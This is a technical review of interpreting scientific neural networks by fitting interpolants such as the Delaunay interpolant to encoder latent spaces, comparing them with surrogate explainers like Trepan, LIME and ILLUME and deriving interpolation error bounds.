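# Interpreting neural networks by fitting interpolants to their latent spaces

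## Encoders, latent spaces and interpolants: the ideas needed

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs are close to the right answers on a collection of examples. The trained network can predict very well, but a person can learn almost nothing from its weights about why a particular input led to a particular output. Chang, Gillette and Maulik (2024), in *Leveraging Interpolation Models and Error Bounds for Verifiable Scientific Machine Learning*, proposed a partial remedy. They cut the network at the point where it has reduced its input to a few numbers, and alongside the rest of the network they used an interpolant to predict the output from those numbers. An interpolant is a much older kind of formula that passes exactly through known values and predicts new ones from the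 training examples around them. A reader can see which examples went into each prediction, and under stated assumptions there is a limit on the formula's error.

### A network in two parts

Many networks work in two steps. An encoder turns the raw input into a short list of numbers, and a head turns that list into the prediction. With x for the input,

prediction = head(encoder(x)).

Chang and colleagues take this split from geometric deep learning, a research programme whose proponents suggest that all modern deep networks divide into layers that learn a representation and layers that predict from it.

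A greyscale image 128 pixels wide and 128 high holds 16,384 brightness values. The encoder reduces them to four numbers, from which the head predicts one quantity. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the image shows the cross-section of a wing, and the quantity is the wing's ratio of lift to drag. The four numbers are the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space, the latent space, so a few thousand training images become a few thousand points, each with a known value. The head has to supply a value for any new point that lands among or near these points. Mathematicians were using interpolants to solve that problem long before anyone trained a neural network, so an interpolant can take the head's place.

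The interpolant could not replace the whole network, because the amount of data needed for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Chang and colleagues judge interpolation over the raw 128×128 images to be well beyond the methods they consider. The interpolant therefore needs the encoder, and the encoder's output is its only information about the image.

### How the four numbers arise

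An encoder can learn together with its head from labelled examples, or without labels from the images alone, as half of an autoencoder. Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues describe the usual method for training an autoencoder in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* (2018). The encoder f turns the image x into a latent point z = f(x), and a second network, the decoder g, turns z back into an image x̂ = g(z). Training adjusts both networks at once to make the reconstruction error small. This error is typically the squared difference between the two images, summed over the pixels, ‖x − x̂‖².

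If the latent list had as many numbers as the image, the encoder and decoder could simply copy the image. With only four numbers they can't, so they have to learn the four that allow the best reconstruction. These may not be the most useful numbers for prediction. For example, a slight change in a wing's outline alters only a few pixels, so it barely affects the reconstruction error, even if it changes the lift a lot.

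Training does not require the first number to be the wing's thickness and the second its tilt, though that would be convenient. A narrow bottleneck often brings out the main ways in which the data vary, according to *Independently Controllable Features* (2017), but the latent dimensions need not mean anything individually.

For the simplest autoencoders, a line of algebra shows why. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) treats the linear case, where the encoder is a matrix B, the decoder is a matrix A, and an image x is rebuilt as ABx. For any invertible matrix C, AB = (AC)(C⁻¹B), so an autoencoder with encoder C⁻¹B and decoder AC rebuilds every image exactly as before, although all the latent numbers may have changed. Both autoencoders have the same reconstruction error, so training does not favor either. The latent numbers have no units for the same reason. If the encoder doubles its first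 output, the decoder can halve it again and nothing is lost.

Prediction heads allow the same freedom. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves, for a model that predicts from learned coordinates, that rotating or reflecting the coordinates changes no prediction if the head changes to match. Rotations don't affect an interpolant because they preserve all distances. Stretching one axis can also leave every prediction unchanged, but it changes distances and so can change the interpolant.

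Suppose an encoder maps a new image to (0, 0) and two training images to (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). The training image at (1, 0) is the nearest neighbour. If the encoder now doubles its first coordinate and the decoder halves it, every reconstruction stays the same, but that training image moves to (2, 0) and the other becomes the nearest. A formula that predicts from nearby examples may then rely on a different example.

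Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in practice in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, when they repeatedly trained the same kind of model from scratch on gene-activity data from cells. The clusters were similar across runs, but the distances between them changed significantly. They propose measuring the distance between two latent points as the length of the shortest path between them, where each path is decoded and its length is measured in the space of the data. Under mild conditions on the decoder, they prove that this distance is the same for any two models that fit the data with the same distribution. Straight-line distance in the latent space has no such guarantee unless the decoder is forced to have zero curvature. Their theorems concern models that also learn a probability distribution over the data, but a plain autoencoder has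 no additional constraint that would fix its distances. The interpolants in the wing study use straight-line distance, so the training examples they identify as neighbours may depend partly on random variation in a single training run.

### Three meanings of "interpolation"

In numerical mathematics, interpolating means finding a function, called an interpolant, that passes exactly through a set of known values and fills in the gaps. Estimating a figure that falls between two lines of a printed table is an example. Regression, by contrast, lets the function miss the known values a little if that makes it smoother or simpler. Chang and colleagues point out that a network built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, is itself made of flat pieces joined together. If it is trained until its error on the training data is practically zero,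 it is an interpolant too. The classical formulas differ from such a network in that a person can trace where a prediction came from.

The word "interpolation" can also describe where a new point lies relative to the training data. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) defines interpolation as the case where the new point lies within the convex hull of the training points, and extrapolation as the case where it lies outside. In two dimensions, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. This definition doesn't depend on the formula used, so a function that fits its training data perfectly may still have to make a prediction at a point far outside the hull, which Chang and colleagues call geometric extrapolation.

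Whether an image falls inside the hull of the training data can depend on whether it is represented as pixels or as a latent point. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* argues that in more than about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked at the last hidden layer of typical networks, whose values the networks use to compute their final answer, and found most test points inside the hull.

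People who build image generators use "interpolation" in another sense, to mean blending. They encode two images, mix their latent points in some proportion α, and decode the mixture, x̂ = g(αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂). Berthelot and colleagues tested this on 32×32 pictures of a single line running outward from the centre. A good blend of two such pictures shows one line at an angle in between, whereas fading one picture into the other gives two faint lines at the halfway point. Ordinary autoencoders blended the pictures with uneven success. A variational autoencoder, which also pushes its latent points towards a chosen probability distribution, drew realistic lines, but their angles did not change smoothly as α varied. A denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild images from noisy copies, often just faded the pixels.

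To improve the blends, the team added a critic, a further network that estimates the mixing proportion from the blended image, and trained the autoencoder to push that estimate to zero. Blends then looked like reconstructions of real images. Prediction also improved. On photographs of house numbers, a one-layer classifier given 256 latent numbers was 22.74% accurate with the basic autoencoder and 85.14% accurate with the new one. Smoother blending probably does not explain the whole gain, since the denoising autoencoder, which blended lines poorly, reached 77.89% on the same task. Still, the result is some reason to think that the space between training points matters for prediction. Unlike this kind of blending, the interpolants in this report return a number rather than an image.

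"Interpolant" has a different meaning in logic. A Craig interpolant is a statement that follows from a premise, implies a conclusion, and uses only terms that appear in both. McMillan (2020), in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, relaxes "implies" to "makes probable" to explain a network's outputs.

### Imitating a network and rivalling it

A surrogate model is a simpler model that stands in for a complicated one. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of the term, which come from different fields. In engineering, a surrogate is a fast substitute for a slow computer simulation, and it may itself be an opaque neural network. In the study of explanations, a surrogate is a simple, readable proxy for an opaque model. The wing example fits both meanings. The network replaces a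 slow airflow simulation, and a readable model can in turn stand in for the network. From here on, "surrogate" has the second meaning.

Explaining a finished network through a surrogate is a post-hoc explanation, one that comes after training and leaves the network as it was. The usual test of it is fidelity, or how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, puts a number on this for a network f and a linear surrogate g:

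fidelity = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x)).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a score of 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always predicting the network's average output. The formula does not use the true value of the quantity, so a surrogate can have high fidelity to a network that is wrong.

Usage varies slightly. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that compare a surrogate's outputs with the black box's, but it also notes a version that may use the true labels as the reference. These comparisons test different things, and the same distinction applies to the data used to fit the simple model. A model fitted to the network's outputs approximates the network, whereas one fitted to the true values is a second attempt at the same problem.

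Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, deliberately built both kinds. One of their cases was a Chicago police score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. The data had 16 features, and according to the police, the score used eight of them. Tan and colleagues trained a "mimic model" on the scores and an "outcome model" on what had happened, using the same features and the same readable type of model for both. The mimic model gave no importance to the eight unused features, which included race and sex, but the outcome model gave them some. The two models can both be right, because the mimic model describes the score and the outcome model describes the events that the score was meant to predict. Someone who read the outcome model as a description of the score would have wrongly concluded that the score used race.

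The interpolants of Chang and colleagues are outcome models, because they pass through the true lift-to-drag ratios rather than the network's predictions of them. The interpolants and the network's head both use the same encoder, so the comparison is only between interpolant and head. Finding them equally accurate is useful, but it does not show that they compute their predictions in the same way.

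An interpolant fitted to the true values at the latent points is an alternative to the head. Fitting it to the head's outputs at the same points instead makes it an approximation of the head. If the head reproduces its training values exactly, the two interpolants are identical. Even then, the interpolant is guaranteed to match the head only at the training points. The two may differ between those points, and most new inputs will map to locations between them or outside the region they cover.

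### Three views of the method

Chang and colleagues want to use interpolants alongside deep learning, mainly when validating a model, as a check on the network and, to a degree, an explanation of it. If an interpolant, which is a simple formula with an error bound, does as well as the network's head from the same latent points, the engineer has some reason to trust the head and can look up the training images behind the interpolant's answer.

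An interpolant takes the latent point as given, so if the encoder puts an image in the wrong place, it will predict from the wrong neighbours and may still give a small error bound. Chang and colleagues found such a case and wrote that the encoder's error "tricks" the bounds. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) also notes that when an encoder has fewer outputs than the data have independent underlying factors, some of the factors are unrecoverable, whichever outputs one examines.

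The third view is that people should build models they can read from the start, at least when the stakes are high. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this case in a 2019 paper, urging readers to "stop explaining black box machine learning models" for high-stakes decisions. Palar and colleagues take a milder position, choosing the readable model when it performs about as well as the opaque one and using post-hoc explanation when simple models aren't accurate enough for the task.

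## The case for surrogate models: simple copies of a network's behaviour

Researchers were fitting simple models to neural networks decades before Chang and colleagues used an interpolant alongside a network's head. In many tasks, a network predicts better than any model a person can read, so replacing the network reduces accuracy. A surrogate avoids this loss because the network still makes the predictions. Fitting a surrogate only requires feeding in inputs and recording the outputs, not access to the network's weights. The same method can therefore describe a neural network, a collection of a thousand decision trees or a type of model not yet invented.

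### Growing a tree by querying a network

*Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) treated rule extraction as a learning problem, with the network's own behaviour as the thing to learn. Ordinary learning is limited to a fixed set of examples, but here the learner can generate as many as it needs, because the network will classify any input. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* then developed this idea into an algorithm called Trepan, which produces a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a class.

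Trepan first has the network classify all the training examples. To choose each question, it also makes up new inputs that fit the answers already given on that branch, and has the network classify those too. Every choice rests on at least 1,000 inputs, whereas a conventional tree-growing algorithm has few examples left by the time it reaches the lower branches. A question can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which packs a lot into one step. Trepan grows the tree where there is most agreement to gain, by scoring each end point n as

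score(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at n and fidelity is the share of those on which tree and network agree. An end point that receives 20% of inputs with 70% agreement scores 0.06, so it comes before one that receives 5% with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025. In the experiments, growth stopped at 15 questions at most.

On records of heart-disease patients, the networks were right 84.5% of the time and Trepan's trees 81.8%. Trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the records were right 71.0% of the time. Trepan's trees were also more accurate than directly learned trees on the other three tasks, although on one of them, recognising stretches of DNA called promoters, the difference was not statistically significant. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5's trees needed 155 questions on average, while Trepan's needed ten and were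 slightly more accurate. Querying the network therefore gave a better model that people could read than learning from the data alone.

The trees agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test cases. Agreement was lowest for promoters, where the tree gave a different answer from the network about one time in seven.

### LIME: a small model for each prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave up on describing the whole model at once. An explanation can rarely be completely faithful, they argue, unless it is the complete description of the model, but it can at least be faithful near the one input that someone is asking about. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), works in four steps:

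1. Make many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of an image.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, using only a few features and counting errors on heavily weighted copies the most.

In symbols, the explanation of a model f at an input x is the simple model g that minimises

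L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which words or patches remain, and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the weight of a copy at distance D, where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term Ω penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite if g uses more than K words, so g can use at most K.

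Suppose a spam filter gives an email a score of 0.90, and only the words "free" and "prize" affect the score. Let the weight halve with each of these words removed, which is the formula above with D² equal to the number of missing words and σ² about 1.44. There are four possible copies:

| Words kept | Filter's score | Weight | Linear model, two words | Linear model, one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
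| free, prize | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| free | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| prize | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| neither | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

With both words allowed, the best fit is g = 0.10 + 0.54 × free + 0.24 × prize, so "free" counts for more than twice as much as "prize". The fit isn't exact because a linear model has to give "free" a single weight, while deleting "free" lowers the filter's score by 0.60 when "prize" is present and by 0.42 when it is absent. The model misses by only 0.02 on the real email, compared with 0.045 if all copies were weighted equally, because the weights put most of the error on the copies furthest from that email. With only one word allowed, the best fit is g = 0.26 + 0.54 × free, and the weighted error L rises ninefold, from 0.0036 to 0.0324. The user decides how much accuracy to trade for brevity by choosing K.

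To test whether LIME picks the right features, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to models that were already interpretable and used at most ten words for any prediction. On average, it recovered over 90% of the words the models used. They also describe two cases where LIME must fail. If a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of patches can explain why, and if a model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it.

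The best argument for the method is that it can be used to identify models that are right for the wrong reasons. One classifier in the study sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, but LIME's explanations attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. Its accuracy was only 57.3% on religious web pages. A version trained without many of these misleading words scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by accuracy on the original test would have picked the worse classifier, but most people who saw explanations of both picked the better one.

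In a smaller experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, and three still did after seeing the explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The students answered the same questions twice and there was no comparison group, so a second look may account for some of the change, but it is unlikely to account for most of it given how many students newly mentioned the snow.

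### One model for all inputs, or one for each

Trepan fits one global surrogate, a tree that covers every input, while LIME fits a new local surrogate for each prediction. A global surrogate lets a reader see the network's overall logic and work out what it would do with an untried input. But it has to be simple to stay readable, so it tends to miss patterns that hold only in some regions of the input space. A local surrogate can follow those patterns, but it doesn't show the overall logic, because a word that matters a lot in one email may matter little in the next.

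*Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) lists further drawbacks of local surrogates. The explanations depend on which altered copies the method draws and on settings such as σ, and a new surrogate must be fitted for every prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that this took about ten minutes per prediction for a large image network. To partly make up for the missing overview, they proposed a procedure that picks a small set of explained predictions that together cover the most important features. This gives the reader a varied sample of the model's behaviour but no single rule that describes it.

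An interpolant combines something of both, since it is one function for all inputs but predicts mainly from nearby training examples.

### Surrogates for networks in physics

For the scientific networks that concern Chang and colleagues, the closest relative is a global surrogate from Arzani, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and generalizing deep learning in physics-based problems with functional linear models*. Their networks take an image, such as a map of how easily fluid passes through a porous material, and predict a physical quantity. An ordinary linear model would give each pixel its own weight and ignore which pixels are neighbours. A functional linear model treats the image as a continuous function f over the plane and adds up weighted integrals of it. For a single output u, it has the form

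u = Σ wₙ · gₙ( ∫ ψₙ(ζ, η) · Tₙf(ζ, η) dζ dη ).

Each term begins with a transformation T of the image, such as squaring every value. The kernel ψ, a pattern of weights across the image, then reduces the image to one number, and g may transform that number, for example by squaring it. Arzani and colleagues use a library of 58 to 2,162 candidate terms and fit the coefficients w by regression, with a penalty that sets many of them to zero. They suggest reading the surviving terms for physical clues. For example, a large coefficient on a wide kernel would mean that distant parts of the image affect the result. They leave the physical interpretation of their models to future work.

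They fitted every model twice, once to the network's outputs and once to the true values. They then tested on inputs outside the range of the training data. In the porous-flow task, for instance, the porous region sat higher in the channel than in any training case. The average errors there were:

| Task | Network | Surrogate fitted to the network | Same type of model fitted to true values |
|---|---|---|---|
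| Strain energy, materials patterned on MNIST characters | 23.98 | 12.53 | 8.93 |
| Strain energy, materials patterned on EMNIST characters | 141.69 | 116.88 | 90.57 |
| Maximum speed of flow in a porous material | 0.17 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Map of flow speeds in a porous material | 0.014 | 0.0073 | 0.0073 |
| Detailed flow in a narrowed vessel from a coarse simulation | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| Stress on the wall of the same vessel | 0.18 | 0.046 | 0.042 |

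Outside the training range, the surrogate beat the network in five of six tasks but did about twice as badly as the network in the sixth, the narrowed vessel. Inside the training range, the network was more accurate in four of the six. Arzani and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that uses the network for familiar inputs and the surrogate for unfamiliar ones, though they note that the boundary between the two may be hard to find.

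The result for maximum flow speed deserves some caution. The penalty that removes terms gave poor test results there, so the team switched to one that shrinks coefficients, usually without eliminating them. The test data therefore influenced the choice of method, and the final model may contain most of its 128 candidate terms, which would make it hard to read.

Unlike Trepan's results, the table shows no advantage in fitting a model to the network, since models fitted directly to the true values did as well or better in every row. A surrogate that corrects a network's errors also can't be a faithful copy of it. For maximum flow speed, the network was off by 0.17 on average and the surrogate by 0.054, so the two differed by at least 0.116 on average. Outside the training range, the surrogate is a better predictor than the network but a poor description of it. Whether even close agreement would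 explain the network is also disputed, as a later section discusses.

### Moving the surrogate to another space

A linear model is easy to interpret but can't follow a curved boundary between classes. An encoder can map the data into a latent space where the boundary is straighter, so a simple global surrogate may fit well there. Piaggesi and colleagues object that most encoders are themselves deep networks, whose latent coordinates nobody can interpret. Telling a loan applicant that the third coordinate was too high would not explain the decision.

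An encoder that multiplies the input by one fixed matrix, z = Wx, avoids the problem, since each latent number is then a plain weighted sum of age, income and so on. But a fixed matrix can't straighten anything curved. ILLUME, the method that Piaggesi and colleagues propose, gives each input its own matrix:

z = W(x) · x.

A neural network produces the matrix W(x). In training, it learns to put two inputs close together in the latent space if they have similar features and similar outputs from the model under study, which the paper calls the black box. The next step fits one global surrogate, such as a linear model with coefficients β, to the black box's outputs at the latent points. Because z is a weighted sum of the original features, the coefficients translate back:

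importance of feature j = Σᵣ βᵣ · Wⱼᵣ(x).

A single global surrogate can give different local explanations for different applicants. Suppose the surrogate has two latent numbers with coefficients 2 and −1. If income has weights 0.3 and 0.1 in one applicant's matrix, income's importance for that applicant is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. For an applicant whose weights are 0.1 and 0.3, it is 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.3 = −0.1.

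Changing the applicant's income also changes the matrix W, so the true rate of change of a latent number is income's weight in W plus a term for how fast W itself is changing. ILLUME's training includes a penalty that keeps this second term small, so that similar applicants get similar matrices and each weight is roughly the true rate of change. Another setting can limit each latent number to as few as two features.

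Piaggesi and colleagues tested ILLUME on artificial classifiers whose correct explanations they could compute, and on 18 real datasets where the black boxes were large collections of decision trees. They compared it with LIME and with SHAP, a related method that uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between a prediction and the average among the features. On artificial classifiers with four features, ILLUME's feature importances had a similarity of 0.59 to the correct ones, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.42 for LIME and 0.30 for SHAP. With 64 features, 48 of them irrelevant, all three scored below 0.1. For explanations in the form of rules, an ordinary decision tree on the original features did best overall, as the team expected, because the artificial classifiers were themselves trees on those features.

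The real datasets have no correct explanations to compare with, so the team measured how little the explanations changed between similar inputs and how closely they followed the black box's outputs. LIME did best on the first measure and SHAP on the second, but ILLUME did not differ significantly from the best method on either. Once trained, ILLUME was also much faster, taking about 0.005 seconds per explanation with 16 features, while LIME and SHAP each took more than 20 seconds with 32 features.

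ILLUME makes each explanation readable, but the neural network that chooses the matrix remains opaque, so a reader can see how much income counted for one applicant but not why it counted differently for another. When the surrogate and the black box disagree about an input, ILLUME uses the explanation of the nearest input on which they agree. The method needs input features that are meaningful in themselves, such as age and income. Individual pixels in a picture of a wing have no such meaning, so translating latent numbers back into weights on pixels would help an engineer very little.

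### Hiding a model's behaviour from its surrogate

LIME's altered copies can be very odd inputs. For a table of people, one version of it adds random noise to each entry separately, which can produce a person whose age, criminal record and time in prison don't fit together. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest owner can exploit this. They trained a detector to tell real records from altered ones, and built a classifier that consults the detector first:

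output = biased model, if the record looks real; harmless model, otherwise.

Real people get the biased decisions. The explainer mostly queries the classifier with altered records, so it mostly sees the harmless model.

One of their tests used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The biased model predicted reoffending from race alone, and the harmless one used a meaningless random feature. Before the attack, LIME's explanation for one defendant gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and every other feature zero. Afterwards, it gave race zero and the random feature 0.42. LIME now ranked the random feature first for every defendant in the held-out data, though the disguised classifier still agreed with the biased model on every real case. The attack worked somewhat less well against SHAP. It displaced race from first place for 84% of defendants, and the disguised classifier matched the biased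 model on only 91% of real cases, probably because the detector misclassified some real records as altered.

The attack requires a malicious owner, but the weakness it exploits also exists when the owner is honest. An honest owner's network has not been trained on impossible people either, so its outputs for them may be a poor guide to how it treats real people, and a surrogate fitted to those outputs will describe them anyway. Trepan could have the same problem, because it makes up inputs by drawing each feature separately from the range seen in training. The physics surrogates mostly avoid it, because in all but one of their experiments Arzani and colleagues queried the network only on its own training inputs.

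One defence is to make the altered inputs more realistic. In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) give the example of SHAP replacing a large house's price with one from elsewhere in the data. The result is often a large house with a low price, which a detector spots easily. They instead generate the replacements with models that have learned how features go together, so that large houses keep high prices. This made LIME and SHAP harder to deceive in their experiments, even though the attackers had the same generators.

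Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for the switch between models instead. Their auditor collects real records and checks whether the classifier's answer for each altered record matches its answers for the most similar real ones. Frequent mismatches suggest a hidden second model. With a suitable threshold, the check caught every attack on three datasets with no false alarms. For LIME, the highest score without an attack was 0.11 and the lowest with one was 0.12, which leaves almost no room for error on new data. The gap for SHAP was wider, from 0.00 to 0.12. The auditor can also replace suspicious records with newly drawn ones, which brought race back into the explanations for the defendant data.

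In *SHLIME*, the most recent of these replies, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original attack with nearly identical results, then multiplied LIME's value for each feature by SHAP's. Deceiving this combination took a more accurate detector than deceiving either method alone. But each attack they tested targeted LIME or SHAP, never the combination, and they acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) attribute the resilience of combined explanations in general to the attacker targeting only one of them. They describe an open debate over whether to repair the explanation methods or train models that are harder to manipulate. Rudin would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for such decisions.

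Another option is to explain each prediction using only real examples close to it. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja rejected an existing method of this kind because, in realistic problems, the examples lie too far apart to give reliable explanations. An interpolant in a latent space also uses only real examples, but they are more likely to be close together because the encoder has first reduced thousands of dimensions to a few.

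## The case for interpolants: three formulas and their error bounds

An engineer who replaces an airflow simulation with a network needs to know how wrong the network's answers may be. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) write that good practice for making such models trustworthy has lagged. Chang and colleagues (Journal of Computational Physics, March 2025) propose checking the network against much older formulas that start from the same latent points.

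Most of their reasons for using interpolants are practical. An interpolant needs no random starting weights or long training run. Of the three they chose, two have no settings to tune and the other has one. In the wing study, fitting and checking the interpolants took about a tenth as much computation as fitting and checking the network. Unlike with an ordinary network, a program can also estimate an interpolant's error, and with the right formula a person can trace each prediction to a few training examples.

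Interpolants do more of their computation at prediction time than networks do, and they require keeping the whole training set in memory, which is a problem if the data are private. Chang and colleagues therefore expect many applications to keep using networks for prediction.

### The Delaunay interpolant

In two dimensions, the Delaunay interpolant joins the training points into triangles that fill their convex hull without overlapping. Its prediction at a new point, the query, is a weighted average of the values at the corners of the triangle containing the query. In d dimensions the triangle becomes a simplex, a shape with d + 1 corners, so with four latent dimensions each prediction uses five training examples.

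Suppose three training points lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and have the values 10, 14 and 20. The query q is at (0.2, 0.3). Let x₀ be one of the corners, and let A be the matrix whose columns are the edges from x₀ to the others. The weights of those other corners solve

A w = q − x₀,

and x₀ gets whatever remains of a total of 1. With x₀ at (0, 0), A is the identity matrix, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.3, which leaves 0.5 for x₀. The prediction is 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 + 0.3 × 20 = 13.8. Chang and colleagues' preprint omits "− x₀" from the equation, apparently by mistake. The omission does no harm here because x₀ is the origin. If the triangle and the query both moved five units right and five units up, though, the printed equation would give weights of 5.2, 5.3 and −9.5.

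Inside the triangle, the correct weights are never negative, so the prediction stays within the range of the corner values.

The same points can usually form triangles in several ways. The mathematician Boris Delaunay published a rule for choosing one in 1934: the circle through the corners of a triangle must have no other training point inside it. In more dimensions, the circle becomes a sphere. The circle through the three corners above has its centre at (0.5, 0.5) and a radius of about 0.71. A fourth training point at (1, 1), with a value of 30, would lie exactly on this circle. If that point moves slightly outwards, the original triangle remains and the prediction is still 13.8. If it moves slightly inwards, the rule splits the square along its other diagonal, so the query falls in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The weights become about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the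 prediction jumps to 15.0.

The usual argument for the rule is that it makes the triangles' angles as large as possible, and interpolation is more accurate and stable on evenly shaped triangles. *Robust interpolation for dispersed gas-droplet flows using statistical learning* (2022) gives this argument but also counts the sudden jumps when the points move as a drawback. Retraining an encoder also moves its latent points, so a Delaunay prediction can change abruptly even if no point has moved far.

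### Finding one simplex

Building the complete triangulation takes time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A single prediction needs only the simplex around the query, and Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, point out that linear programming can find it far more cheaply. Linear programming minimises a weighted sum subject to linear conditions. In this case the unknowns are one weight for each training point:

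minimise Σ wᵢ‖xᵢ‖², subject to Σ wᵢxᵢ = q, Σ wᵢ = 1 and every wᵢ ≥ 0.

The weights must satisfy d + 1 equations, so an optimal solution needs at most d + 1 positive weights. The training points with positive weights are the corners of the Delaunay simplex. If the fourth point in the example is at (0.9, 0.9), inside the circle, the sum is 0.50 for the original triangle and 0.46 for the new one. The program minimizes this sum, so its solution uses the new triangle, in agreement with the circle rule.

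Chang and colleagues use DelaunaySparse, a package that Chang and others published in 2020. It computes only the part of the triangulation needed for the queries, so it remains usable in medium to high dimensions.

No set of non-negative weights satisfies the equations for a query outside the convex hull, so the method moves the query to the nearest point of the hull and interpolates there. With only the three original points, a query at (0.8, 0.6) moves to (0.6, 0.4), on the edge between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the prediction is 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 20 = 16.4. Extending the flat surface through the three values would give 19.2. Projection is more cautious because it keeps the prediction within the range of the training values, but it gives the same prediction for every query that projects to the same point, however far away the query is.

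### The bound, and how a thin triangle inflates it

A Delaunay prediction is exact if the true function f is flat across the simplex, in the sense that its slope is constant. The error comes from the slope changing. Let γ be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, the largest rate at which the slope of f can change per unit of distance. For f(x) = x², whose slope is 2x, γ is 2. Chang and colleagues start from the bound

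|f(q) − prediction| ≤ (γ/2) · ‖q − x₀‖² + (√d · γ · k² / 2σ) · ‖q − x₀‖.

Here x₀ is the corner nearest to the query, k is the length of the longest edge from x₀, and σ is the smallest singular value of A. σ approaches zero as the edges from x₀ get closer to lying on one line or in one plane.

The two terms come from two steps of a proof. Extrapolating from x₀ to the query with the true slope at x₀ gives an error of at most (γ/2)‖q − x₀‖², because γ limits how fast the slope can change. The interpolant, however, uses the slope that makes it exact at the other corners, where extrapolating with the true slope would give an error of at most γk²/2. Solving for the interpolant's slope from these d conditions can magnify the errors by up to √d/σ, and the resulting difference in slope is multiplied by the distance from x₀ to q.

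In the example, the corner nearest the query is (0, 0), at a distance of 0.36. Both edges have length 1 and σ = 1. With γ = 2, the bound is 0.13 + 0.51 = 0.64, so the true value must lie between about 13.2 and 14.4. One function that fits is f(x, y) = 10 + 3x + 9y + x² + y², which has the right values at the corners and γ = 2. Its value at the query is 13.43, so the interpolant's error is 0.37.

Suppose the third corner moves from (0, 1) to (0.96, 0.28). It is still at distance 1 from the origin, but the triangle is much thinner and σ falls to 0.2. For a query inside the new triangle at the same distance from the origin as before, the second term grows fivefold and the bound rises to 2.68. An even thinner triangle could raise the bound without limit.

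Much of this inflation comes from the proof and not from the interpolation. A shorter argument compares f(q) with each corner directly and gives

|f(q) − prediction| ≤ (γ/2) · Σ wᵢ‖xᵢ − q‖².

For the original triangle this limit is 0.37. The function above reaches it, so no smaller limit could hold for every function with γ = 2. For the sliver the limit is about 0.23. Thin triangles can badly distort the slope of an interpolant, but they need not harm the predicted value. Apart from a constant, the linear program minimises the same sum that appears in this limit, so the Delaunay simplex has the smallest limit of this kind among all the simplices that the training points could form around a query. This is a better reason for the Delaunay rule than the shape of its triangles.

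### From a guarantee to an estimate

Both limits depend on γ, which is unknown for real data. Chang and colleagues therefore use a relaxed estimate that requires f, but not its gradient, to have a Lipschitz constant L, meaning a largest slope. This weaker assumption suits functions with kinks. For a real dataset, though, L also has to be estimated from the training examples, so the error bound is no longer guaranteed.

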